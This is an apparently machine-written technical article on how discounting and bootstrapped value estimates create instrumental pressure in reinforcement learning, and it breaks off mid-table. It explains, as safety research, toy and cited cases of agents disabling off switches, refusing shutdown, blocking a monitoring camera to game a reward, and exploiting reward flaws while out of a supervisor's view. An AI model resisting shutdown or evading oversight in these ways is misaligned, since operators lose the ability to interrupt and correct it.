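# Bootstrapped value estimates and instrumental pressure in reinforcement learning

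## What are rewards, returns and value estimates?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program isn't shown the right action. It tries actions and receives numerical scores for the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Programs trained this way play backgammon and Go and control simulated robots. Since 2022, reinforcement learning has also been a regular stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

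Most of these methods train on the total reward over time, not just the reward for the latest step. An action can then be worth taking purely for what it leads to, as when a chess program gives up a piece to win ten moves later. Safety researchers worry that the same mechanism could encourage gathering resources, tampering with oversight or avoiding shutdown, because these can make later reward easier to get, almost regardless of what the reward is for. Whether a training method pushes towards such actions depends on how far ahead it counts reward, and possibly on how it estimates future reward.

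### Reward and return

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides every problem into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent has some information about its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent chooses using a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The policy alone determines the agent's behaviour, so training an agent means changing its policy.

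Many tasks break up into episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, and each episode starts afresh after the last one ends. Other tasks go on indefinitely. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model is the policy, and one complete response is an episode.

Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as outside the agent and beyond its power to change at will, because the reward defines the task. This boundary is a convention. In a working system, software, sensors or human graders produce the reward, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions may be able to interfere with them.

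A reward covers one step. The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. In a task without an end that sum can be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The sum has a shorter form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which means that the return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Much of the theory of value estimates builds on this equation.

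Small changes in γ greatly affect the weight of distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its weight at γ = 0.9, 37% at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. A rough measure of how far ahead a discount factor reaches is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10, 100 and 1,000 steps for these three values. The same expression is the return from an endless reward of 1 per step. The weight falls gradually, so a big enough reward beyond that horizon can still outweigh a small one close by.

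The horizon is measured in steps, and a step can be any length. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to walk using steps of a hundredth of a second. Their two-legged robot learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, a horizon of one to two seconds in episodes that could last twenty. Their stated goal was to maximise the undiscounted total reward, but they set γ below 1 because distant rewards make the training signal noisy, and they accepted some bias in exchange for less noise. So the optimisation horizon, meaning how many steps of future reward count when training adjusts an action, can be far shorter than the task.

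The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1. The horizon is then limited only by the end of the episode.

A discount factor of 1 can also remove the incentive to finish a task quickly. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because every route that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes. With γ = 0.99, the robot would have an incentive to escape quickly, since an escape on the tenth step would be worth about 0.91 and an escape on the hundredth about 0.37.

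When γ = 0, the sum includes only the next reward. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". *MONA* (2025), a safety proposal, builds on myopic training, which adjusts each action using only that step's reward. If actions affected only the immediate reward, maximising each reward separately would also maximise their sum. In most interesting tasks, though, actions also affect which states come next, so choosing the largest immediate reward can prevent the agent from getting larger rewards later.

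### Value estimates

An agent has to choose actions before it knows what return will follow, so it needs predictions. The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Both values depend on the policy. For example, the same chess position has a higher value for a player who knows how to win from it.

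A state that always yields a low reward can still have a high value if states with high rewards regularly follow it. Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values are only predictions of reward, but values should guide decisions.

An agent seldom has access to the true values, so it uses a value estimate, V(s), which is a learned prediction of the return. The estimate can be stored in a table with one number per state if the problem is small, while in a large problem it is the output of a neural network.

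True values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over every action a, every next state s′ and every reward r. The factor π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′ with reward r. The value of a state therefore equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If γ is below 1, or episodes are sure to end, the true values are the only numbers that satisfy the equation for every state at once.

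Estimates generally violate it, and the violation is something to learn from. Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. The agent goes from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and updates its estimate:

V(s) := V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α (alpha) is a small positive number that sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, r + γV(s′). The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The agent has already received the reward r, but the other part of the target, γV(s′), is an estimate of all the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. This term is called the bootstrap, and bootstrapping means updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate.

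A Monte Carlo update waits instead. The agent plays on to the end of the episode, adds up the discounted rewards it received after leaving s, and uses that observed return G as the target:

V(s) := V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The Monte Carlo target is the observed return and contains no value estimate, whereas the temporal-difference target includes the estimate for the next state. Suppose V(s) is 5, V(s′) is 6, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the step size α is 0.1. The temporal-difference target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so V(s) rises at once to about 5.19. If the episode then goes badly and the return from s is 3, a Monte Carlo update would instead have lowered V(s) from 5 to 4.8. Although the two updates can disagree on a single visit, both methods converge to the true value v(s) over many visits, given a fixed policy, a table of values and step sizes that shrink suitably. Both therefore estimate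 the same quantity, which includes later rewards.

Temporal-difference learning can also reinforce an action that receives no reward. Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal, which defines the problem, from the reinforcement signal, which directs the changes made in learning. In temporal-difference methods, the reinforcement signal is the temporal-difference error. An action with zero reward can produce a positive error because it leads to a state with a higher estimated value.

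### From values to instrumental pressure

To change a policy, training needs to know whether an action was better or worse than the alternatives. The advantage of an action measures this:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

The advantage is positive when the action does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state and negative when it does worse. Many methods adjust the policy directly, making actions with positive estimated advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A learned value function that helps to train a policy in this way is called a critic. Sutton and Barto use "critic" only for value functions that bootstrap, and call the others baselines. The word is often used more loosely, so a method with a critic does not necessarily bootstrap.

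Schulman and colleagues split the advantage up by delay, and the split makes it possible to say precisely what instrumental pressure is. Let χ₀ be the difference an action makes to the expected reward on its own step, compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state. Let χ₁ be the difference it makes to the reward one step later, χ₂ two steps later, and so on. Then

A(s, a) = χ₀ + γχ₁ + γ²χ₂ + …

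The term χ₀ reflects the action's own reward, and the later terms reflect the action's effect on the future. Instrumental pressure is the push, positive or negative, that training gives an action because of those later terms. It disappears from the sum when γ = 0.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Recharging earns a reward of 0, while waiting may bring in a can, so recharging is never better than waiting in terms of the immediate reward. But a full battery lets the robot search without the risk of running flat, which earns a reward of −3. Training can therefore favour recharging over waiting only because of later rewards in the return.

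Here the pressure is harmless and intended, since a can-collecting robot should keep its battery charged. But the definition applies whether or not the designers wanted the later benefit, so it also covers gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals from the current state.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of long-horizon training often treat three questions as one: whether rewards arrive at each step, whether the objective counts future rewards, and whether training estimates future reward by bootstrapping. For a given method, the answer to one mostly doesn't determine the answers to the others.

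Frequent rewards do not make training myopic. The walking robots received a reward on every step, partly for forward speed, but were trained on the sum of rewards over many steps. Values can also be estimated without bootstrapping when the only reward comes at the end. In blackjack, for example, every reward before the end of the game is zero, and Sutton and Barto estimate values by averaging the returns of many complete games.

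The horizon can also be set separately from bootstrapping, as in the method that Schulman and colleagues used. The discount factor γ controls how much later rewards count, while λ (lambda), also from 0 to 1, controls how heavily the advantage estimate relies on bootstrapping. At λ = 0 the estimate is the one-step temporal-difference error. At λ = 1 it is the observed discounted return minus V(s), with no estimated value in place of future reward. With γ at 0.995 and λ at 1, the horizon is about 200 steps and the advantage estimates use no bootstrapping. On the task of getting a fallen robot to its feet, the results at λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 were roughly the same.

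In some language model training, the only reward comes at the end of the response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic alongside the model and bootstraps from the critic's estimates when λ is below 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Yang and colleagues find that most methods for language models, like GRPO, rely on complete returns, and that PPO is the main exception.

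| When do rewards arrive? | Do future rewards count? | Does training bootstrap? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Yes | Yes | Robot learning to stand, λ = 0.96 |
| Every step | Yes | No | The same robot, λ = 1 |
| Only at the end | Yes | Yes | Language model with a final score, PPO with λ below 1 |
| Only at the end | Yes | No | Language model with a final score, GRPO |
| Every step | No | No | Myopic training |
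| Only at the end | No | No | Myopic training in which only the last action receives a reward |

The three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but the table omits two because bootstrapping has no effect when future rewards do not count. At γ = 0, the term γV(s′) is zero, so the temporal-difference target is just the reward r. The last row is possible but nearly useless, since every action before the final one trains on a reward of zero. Training myopically on a long task therefore requires a reward for the intermediate steps.

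Instrumental pressure depends on the second column. It can arise in any row where future rewards count, but not in the others unless someone builds a forecast of the future into the step's own reward. Removing the critic from a language model's training changes only the third column. The score given at the end of a response still raises or lowers the probability of its early tokens.

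## How does a later reward change an earlier choice?

In a simple example, an agent is doing a job that its overseers may want to cut short. In its first state it has two actions. If it picks "comply", it hands in its work so far, receives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. If it picks "prepare", it uses a step to disable its off switch, for a reward of −0.1, and then passes through two more states, P1 and P2. The step out of P1 earns 0, and the step out of P2 completes the full job, earns 1 and ends the episode.

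No reward in this example refers to the switch, and on the next reward alone complying is better by 0.4. The return from complying is 0.3 at any discount factor, because nothing follows it. The return from preparing is

−0.1 + γ × 0 + γ² × 1 = −0.1 + γ²

This is larger than 0.3 when γ² is above 0.4, so preparing wins once γ exceeds about 0.63.

| Discount factor γ | Return from "comply" | Return from "prepare" | Better action |
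|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | Comply |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Comply |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.71 | Prepare |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Prepare |

The rows differ only in the weight on later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the final reward adds 0.81 to the value of preparing. This instrumental pressure outweighs the 0.4 that the agent gives up on the first step.

The threshold rises with the delay. If the final reward came ten steps after preparing instead of two, γ would have to exceed about 0.91, and for a hundred steps, about 0.991. A long horizon doesn't guarantee that preparing is the better action. If complying earned 0.95, it would be better even at γ = 1.

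### How the value spreads backwards

The agent starts without knowing any of these returns. Suppose it learns them by temporal-difference updates, with one estimate for the action "prepare" and one each for the states P1 and P2. All estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. The learning rate α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. The agent updates after every step and, for now, tries "prepare" in every episode.

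In the first episode, the target for "prepare" is its reward plus the discounted estimate for P1, or −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1. The target for P1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The step out of P2 earns 1 and nothing follows it, so the estimate for P2 rises to 1. The agent has now collected the final reward, but its estimate for "prepare" reflects only the immediate reward of −0.1.

The second episode is identical to the first, but the estimates are different. "Prepare" stays at −0.1 because the estimate for P1 is still 0 when the agent makes that update. One step later, the estimate for P1 rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode, the target for "prepare" uses this new estimate, so it rises to −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71.

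| Estimate | At the start | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepare" | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| P1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of the final reward thus moves back one step per episode. Everyday predictions can change the same way. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a commuter who predicts the time left at each stage of the drive home. On leaving the highway the commuter expects 15 more minutes, but a slow truck makes it 23. With a learning rate of 1, a temporal-difference update raises that estimate only to 20, which is the 10 minutes spent reaching the next stage plus the 10 minutes the commuter then expected to need. The last 3 minutes of delay raise the estimate for the road behind the truck, and affect the estimate for the highway exit only on a later drive.

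A Monte Carlo update needs a single episode. Once the agent has finished, it adds up what it received after choosing "prepare":

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.71

Sutton and Barto show that if the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error equals the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors. In the first episode those errors are −0.1, 0 and 1, and −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 is again 0.71, so the three updates together already contained the information in the Monte Carlo error. The reward's effect spreads back slowly partly because of the order of the updates. If the agent stored the episode and made the same one-step updates from the last step to the first, then after one episode P2 would become 1, P1 would become 0.9 and "prepare" would become 0.71.

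The run above also assumed that the agent keeps trying "prepare". After the first episode the estimate is −0.1, so an agent that always picked the action with the highest estimate would comply from then on and never find the better return. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists ignoring exploration among the practical pitfalls of these methods. If the agent instead tried "prepare" at random in one episode out of twenty, it would take about 60 episodes on average to learn the preference by one-step updates in forward order, and about 20 by Monte Carlo.

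In this example, the off switch keeps working because the agent explores too little, but limited exploration does not make agents safe in general. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid tasks where the visible reward and the intended behaviour could differ. Early in training, the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered the safer ones.

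### The objective creates the preference

Both learning methods arrive at 0.71 because both estimate the same return. At γ = 0.5, the value of "prepare" would reach 0.15 after three episodes with one-step updates or one episode with a Monte Carlo update, and the agent would go on to comply either way. So in this example the method affects how soon the agent learns which action is better, and γ determines which action that is. The return objective creates the preference for preparing, and bootstrapping is one way of learning it. The methods can give different results when value estimates are wrong, but the pressure exists without such errors because it is present in the exact returns.

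An older experiment with neural networks fits this account, with one complication. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small warehouse in which an agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of trapping it until the episode ends. Pressing a button away from the direct route takes a few extra steps but disables the tile, so the agent can always reach the goal. The researchers trained A2C and Rainbow agents, both with γ = 0.99. A2C learned to press the button, whereas Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions.

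Both algorithms bootstrap, but they estimate different returns. A2C learns the return of its own behaviour, including the interruptions, while Rainbow learns the return from taking the best available action in each later state. The researchers changed the program slightly so that when an interruption overrode Rainbow's chosen move, Rainbow learned from the move that actually took place. The losses then lowered the estimated value of the forced move and did not affect the estimate for walking on. Rainbow therefore valued the tile as if it could always walk on, so pressing the button gained nothing. The pressure to disable an off switch depends on whether the estimated return includes the losses from being switched off.

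Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, ran a harder version of this test. The agent received a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, with γ at 0.95, and had to pass a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. It could refuse the request without penalty, or first detour to a button that disabled the tile. A second tile, with its own button, represented shutdowns from an unauthorised source. After ordinary actor-critic training, only about 6% of 64 trained agents accepted shutdown when both tiles were active. Hudson also trained agents that could not refuse. About 63% of those went to the button for the authorised tile, and about 80% did so when the unauthorised tile was already off.

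An agent that can't refuse has a one in ten chance of getting past an active tile, and each extra step multiplies the weight of the goal reward by γ = 0.95. Taking a detour to disable the tile therefore raises the expected return as long as the detour adds no more than 44 steps. At γ = 0.5, the limit would be 3 steps.

These rates don't measure how often an agent would find such a strategy by itself. Before the main training, Hudson had the agents practise on 512 episodes of optimal routes, some of which used the buttons. The agents refused shutdown in every one of these episodes, so they didn't have to discover the strategy through exploration and began the main training already biased towards refusing. The experiment is better evidence that training on returns leaves such behaviour in place, and that blocking one way of avoiding shutdown can push an agent towards another.

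Hudson's proposed remedy sets γ to 0 and uses a different reward, which includes a forecast of the long-run return and a bonus for accepting shutdown. Agents trained with it accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, close to the maximum possible. Because the reward changed along with γ, the result doesn't isolate the effect of a short horizon.

### Rewards at every step

As long as training adds the rewards up, giving some reward at each step instead of holding it all until the end doesn't remove the pressure to prepare in the comply-or-prepare example, and can strengthen it. If the designers add a reward of 0.1 for progress on the step out of P1, the return from preparing becomes −0.1 + 0.1γ + γ², which is 0.80 at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.71. The threshold falls from 0.63 to about 0.58. If they instead split the final reward, giving 0.5 on leaving P1 and 0.5 on leaving P2, the threshold falls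 further, to about 0.52. In both cases part of the payoff arrives sooner, so it is discounted less.

With the same rewards, myopic training (γ = 0) keeps the target for "prepare" at −0.1 in every episode. The estimate for P2 still rises to 1 because the last step earns 1. But the update for P1 multiplies that estimate by zero, so the agent complies with or without the added rewards.

*MONA* varied the horizon in a similar way. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, so the designers expect one box per episode. The agent can get around this by blocking the camera's line of sight with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The agent also receives an extra reward at each step, based on how useful that step is for the intended one-box solution. With a horizon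 of one step, the agent followed the intended route. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera despite the extra reward.

Designers can also remove the preference by changing the reward for the harmful step. At γ = 0.9, the agent no longer prefers to prepare if the reward for preparing falls below −0.51. A penalty of that size works under either method of learning, but someone has to recognise and penalise the harmful step and every other action that serves the same purpose. The detours in Hudson's grid world show what can happen when one of those actions is left unpenalised.

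### Preparing without foresight

An agent that learns in this way doesn't have to plan or understand what an off switch is. When it returns to the first state after the third episode, it compares two stored numbers, 0.71 for "prepare" and 0.30 for "comply" (assuming it has tried complying at least once), and picks the action with the larger number. It doesn't predict that it will pass through P1 and P2. The 0.71 reflects what followed "prepare" in earlier episodes, but it doesn't identify the later event that produced it. The stored number would be the same if "prepare" had earned 0.71 immediately and ended the episode.

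The agent also unlearns the preference one step at a time. Suppose the designers remove the final reward after the third episode, so that preparing leads to no reward. With the same one-step updates, P2 drops to 0 in the next episode, P1 drops to 0 in the one after that, and "prepare" falls back to −0.1 in the third. The agent therefore disables its off switch three more times, even though it saw the first time that the reward was gone. An agent that reasoned ahead from that observation would stop after the first time.

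Agents that can reason ahead may come to favour preparing before they have ever tried it. Simpler agents don't plan to avoid shutdown, so looking for signs of a plan would miss their preference. Good behaviour can be equally hard to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in a text version of the warehouse without training them on it. One model scored very well on accepting interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked into the tile on purpose and, once shut down, concluded that it must have picked the item up.

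Training on returns produces useful preparation in the same way. Suppose "prepare" now means fetching a key, P1 means walking to a locked storeroom, P2 means bringing out the parcel a customer ordered, and "comply" means reporting that the door is locked. Fetching the key gives a reward of −0.1, as before, and bringing out the parcel gives a reward of 1. The estimates go through the same values over the same three episodes, and the agent learns to fetch the key. The update rule uses only rewards and estimates, so it treats the key and the off switch alike. With these rewards, setting γ below 0.63 would keep the agent from disabling its off switch, but also from fetching the key.

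## What does bootstrapping add to learning from full returns?

In the comply-or-prepare example, temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning reached the same value because the agent followed the whole route to the reward in every episode and nobody stopped it. Training data usually doesn't meet these conditions. Bootstrapping can give an action a different value than full returns would when experience is incomplete, estimates are inaccurate, or an operator steps in. The difference is sometimes large enough to change which action the agent prefers.

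### Joining experience from separate episodes

Suppose an agent has stored two episodes. In the first, it moves from state S to state P, takes a poor action there and earns 0. The second starts in P, where the agent takes a better action and earns a reward of 1. Neither episode contains both S and the reward.

Monte Carlo learning gives S a value of 0, the only return the agent has observed from there. For P it averages the two returns and gets 0.5. Temporal-difference learning, repeated over the stored steps until the estimates settle, also gives P a value of 0.5. But its target for S contains the estimate for P, so at γ = 0.9 the value of S becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though the agent has never received a reward after visiting S.

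Q-learning goes further. It is a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action, using this target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target uses the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state, as if the agent will take that action. In P, the wasted action has an estimate of 0 and the better action an estimate of 1, so the target for moving from S to P is 0.9. The agent will now go from S through P to the reward, a route it has never taken.

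The same can happen when the move from S to P disables an off switch. The agent could come to favour that move without ever having completed an episode in which it led to reward. With Monte Carlo learning and a table of values, the agent would first have to complete both halves of the route in one episode.

The extra credit to S is justified if P is the same situation however the agent got there. Both episodes are then evidence about P, and temporal-difference learning makes better use of them. But if arriving from S locks the door to the reward and the description of P leaves that out, Monte Carlo learning correctly gives S no credit.

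Researchers call this joining of experience "stitching". When values are stored in a table, stitching requires two episodes to pass through exactly the same state, which rarely happens in large problems. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) studies stitching on a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid have 560 possible arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid have more than a million. A neural network, however, tends to give similar values to similar states, including states the agent has never visited. Learning from one episode can therefore change the agent's estimates for another, even if the episodes share no states and training doesn't bootstrap.

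In one test, agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, some boxes were already in place during training, but none were in the test. Agents trained on Monte Carlo returns could also combine their experience. Temporal-difference learning did slightly better, but the size of the network mattered much more. On the diagonal task, performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even temporal-difference learning could fail, because the agents reached half-finished arrangements that never appeared in training.

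The sharp contrast between the two methods therefore holds mainly when values are stored in a table. With a large network, removing bootstrapping does little to stop an agent from combining separate experiences into a new strategy.

### Looking past a time limit

Designers often stop training episodes early only to restart the agent somewhere new. For example, they might stop each episode after ten steps when the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step. If the learning algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of the task, it gives the last step a value of 1, because it counts no rewards after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it gives the first step a value of about 9.6.

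The algorithm can instead treat the cutoff as a gap in the data and bootstrap through it. The target for the last step is then 1 + 0.99V, the same as for every other step. The estimate rises towards 100, the solution to V = 1 + 0.99V, although the total reward in an episode is never more than 10.

A Monte Carlo return can't include reward beyond the cutoff, because the agent never observed any. Bootstrapping can estimate that reward, which can make the optimisation horizon longer than the training episodes and create instrumental pressure. Suppose this agent can take an action that lowers its reward by 2 once and adds 0.1 to every later reward. If the episode really ends after ten steps, the later gains from taking the action at the start total only about 0.86, less than the 2 it loses. If the algorithm bootstraps through the cutoff, they total 9.9.

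Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested both treatments in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their grids has a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 point, standing still is free, and episodes last three steps. A Q-learning agent that knew the remaining time and treated the limit as an end walked to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. An agent that bootstrapped through the limit learned to head for the 50-point goal, as if it had unlimited time.

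The standard agent also treated the time limit as termination, but it couldn't observe the time remaining. For cells not next to a goal, two thirds of its updates for a move included the value of the next cell and one third didn't. Averaging these conflicting targets spread value to cells from which no goal could be reached in time. By the researchers' formula, a cell four moves from the 50-point goal would have a value of about 12, even though episodes lasted only three steps. The agent headed for the goal anyway and lost points on each move. Learning from complete returns doesn't spread value in this way, although a Monte Carlo agent that can't observe the time remaining may still choose badly.

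The same choice affected simulated robots. With bootstrapping through the limit, a one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the limit was treated as a real end and the robot could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. The dive gained distance, and the fall carried no penalty because the episode was over. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, training episodes of 50 steps were usually long enough to reach only one target. Agents that bootstrapped through the limit did far better than standard agents in tests lasting 1,000 steps.

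Of the two robots, only the hopping one has an incentive to protect things it would need after the limit. Short episodes therefore reduce instrumental pressure only if training treats their end as final.

### Gains that do not exist

The maximum in the Q-learning target can also make the target too high when the value estimates contain random errors. Suppose two actions in some state are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is −1 a quarter of the time, when both errors are negative, and +1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, even though each estimate is right on average. At γ = 0.9, this adds 0.45 on average to the target for any action that leads to that state.

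In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt showed how large the error can become in a simulated game of roulette. The agent could place any of 170 bets, nearly all with an average loss of about 5 cents per dollar, or walk away for $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Each bet led back to the same table, so the inflated maximum became part of the next target. A different learning-rate schedule lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which would still keep the agent gambling.

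Monte Carlo estimates are noisy too, so an agent that picks the highest of several will often pick one that is too high. But that estimate doesn't enter the targets for earlier actions, because those targets contain only observed rewards.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates and trains them on separate experience. It uses one table to choose the next action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with two worthless actions, the second table's error for the chosen action is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the expected estimate is 0, the correct value. When the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate because it sometimes chooses the worse one.

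The bias also appears in deep networks. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, studied DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari video games. In the six games they plotted, DQN's value estimates ended up consistently higher than the returns the trained agents collected. In two games with extreme overestimates, the agents' scores dropped when the overestimation began. A version that separated choosing an action from valuing it gave more accurate estimates and scored much higher on several games.

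Overestimated values change an agent's preferences only if some are overestimated more than others, which is what happens in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the exact values of a few sampled states and found that a curve flexible enough to match those points could be further off between them than a less flexible one. A network likewise assigns values to states the agent has never visited. Taking the maximum over actions tends to select estimates that are too high, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. An agent that has never disabled its off switch might therefore overestimate what it would gain by doing so. It might also underestimate the gain, which would discourage it from trying.

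The bias could favour power in particular, because Van Hasselt and colleagues found that it typically grows with the number of actions. With errors of +1 or −1, the expected maximum is 0 for a single worthless action, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for four. Noise alone can make a state with many options look better than a state with few. But the Atari experiments tested only whether the errors hurt the agents' play, not whether agents came to prefer such states.

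This bias comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values, so not all bootstrapping has it. A critic that estimates the value of the current policy averages over the actions that policy takes. Its estimates can still be wrong, but they don't have this upward bias.

### Interruptions that leave no trace

Bootstrapping can also leave a real loss out of an action's value. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the job, it has more reason to stay inside.

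They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides during training, it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a closely related method, doesn't. Sarsa is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and its target is

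r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best-looking action whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose a robot can enter a corridor or take a detour worth 6. Entering the corridor earns no immediate reward. Once inside, walking on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, but an operator forces the robot to stand still half the time. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for entering is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best action, walking on, even when the operator prevents it. The Sarsa target is 9 when the robot walks on and 0 when the operator stops it, which averages 4.5. Since the detour is worth 6, a Q-learning robot learns to enter the corridor and a Sarsa robot learns to take the detour.

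Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a small change fixes Sarsa. When the operator overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Their proofs assume a finite environment, a table of values and an agent that never stops exploring every action. Because of the last assumption, the operator can't interrupt every time from the start, although the probability of interruption can rise towards 1.

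They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy are as easy to fix. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients, which make actions with high returns more likely, among the methods that need modification to be safely interruptible. The reason is again the learning target, because the observed return is reduced by any reward the agent lost when the operator stopped it.

Their off-switch gridworld, in which A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, fits this account. The researchers wanted agents to be indifferent to the interruption tile, so their safety score counted only episodes without an interruption, in which going to the button is wasted effort. Pressing the button made a difference of only 4 points. They trained each algorithm 20 times for a million steps, in episodes of at most 100 steps, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

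A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways, so that comparison can't isolate the cause. Langlois and Everitt (2021) repeated the test with simpler algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa learned to leave the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it. The evolution strategy tries out variations of a policy and keeps those with higher total reward. It uses no value estimates, so the incentive to disable the switch doesn't require bootstrapping. In this setting, the kind of bootstrapping used by Q-learning and the modified Sarsa removed the incentive.

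Langlois and Everitt also built a small game in which an agent can do a task in simulation or for real, and can do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. Real work earns 2 points more than simulated work. A supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose real work and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without interference. The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most reward. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught may be preferable, because they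 expose the faulty reward.

An algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore harm to its own ability to act. In another gridworld, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning learned to drink, because its target assumes that it can still take the best action afterwards. Ordinary Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, just as it had learned to avoid interruptions.

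The protection also depends on how the training software records a shutdown. Suppose entering the corridor switches the robot off half the time, ending all reward, and the software records this as an ordinary change of state. Q-learning then averages a target of 9 with a target of 0 to get 4.5, so it learns to take the detour too.

| Method | How the software records the interruption | Average target for entering | Robot's choice |
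|---|---|---|---|
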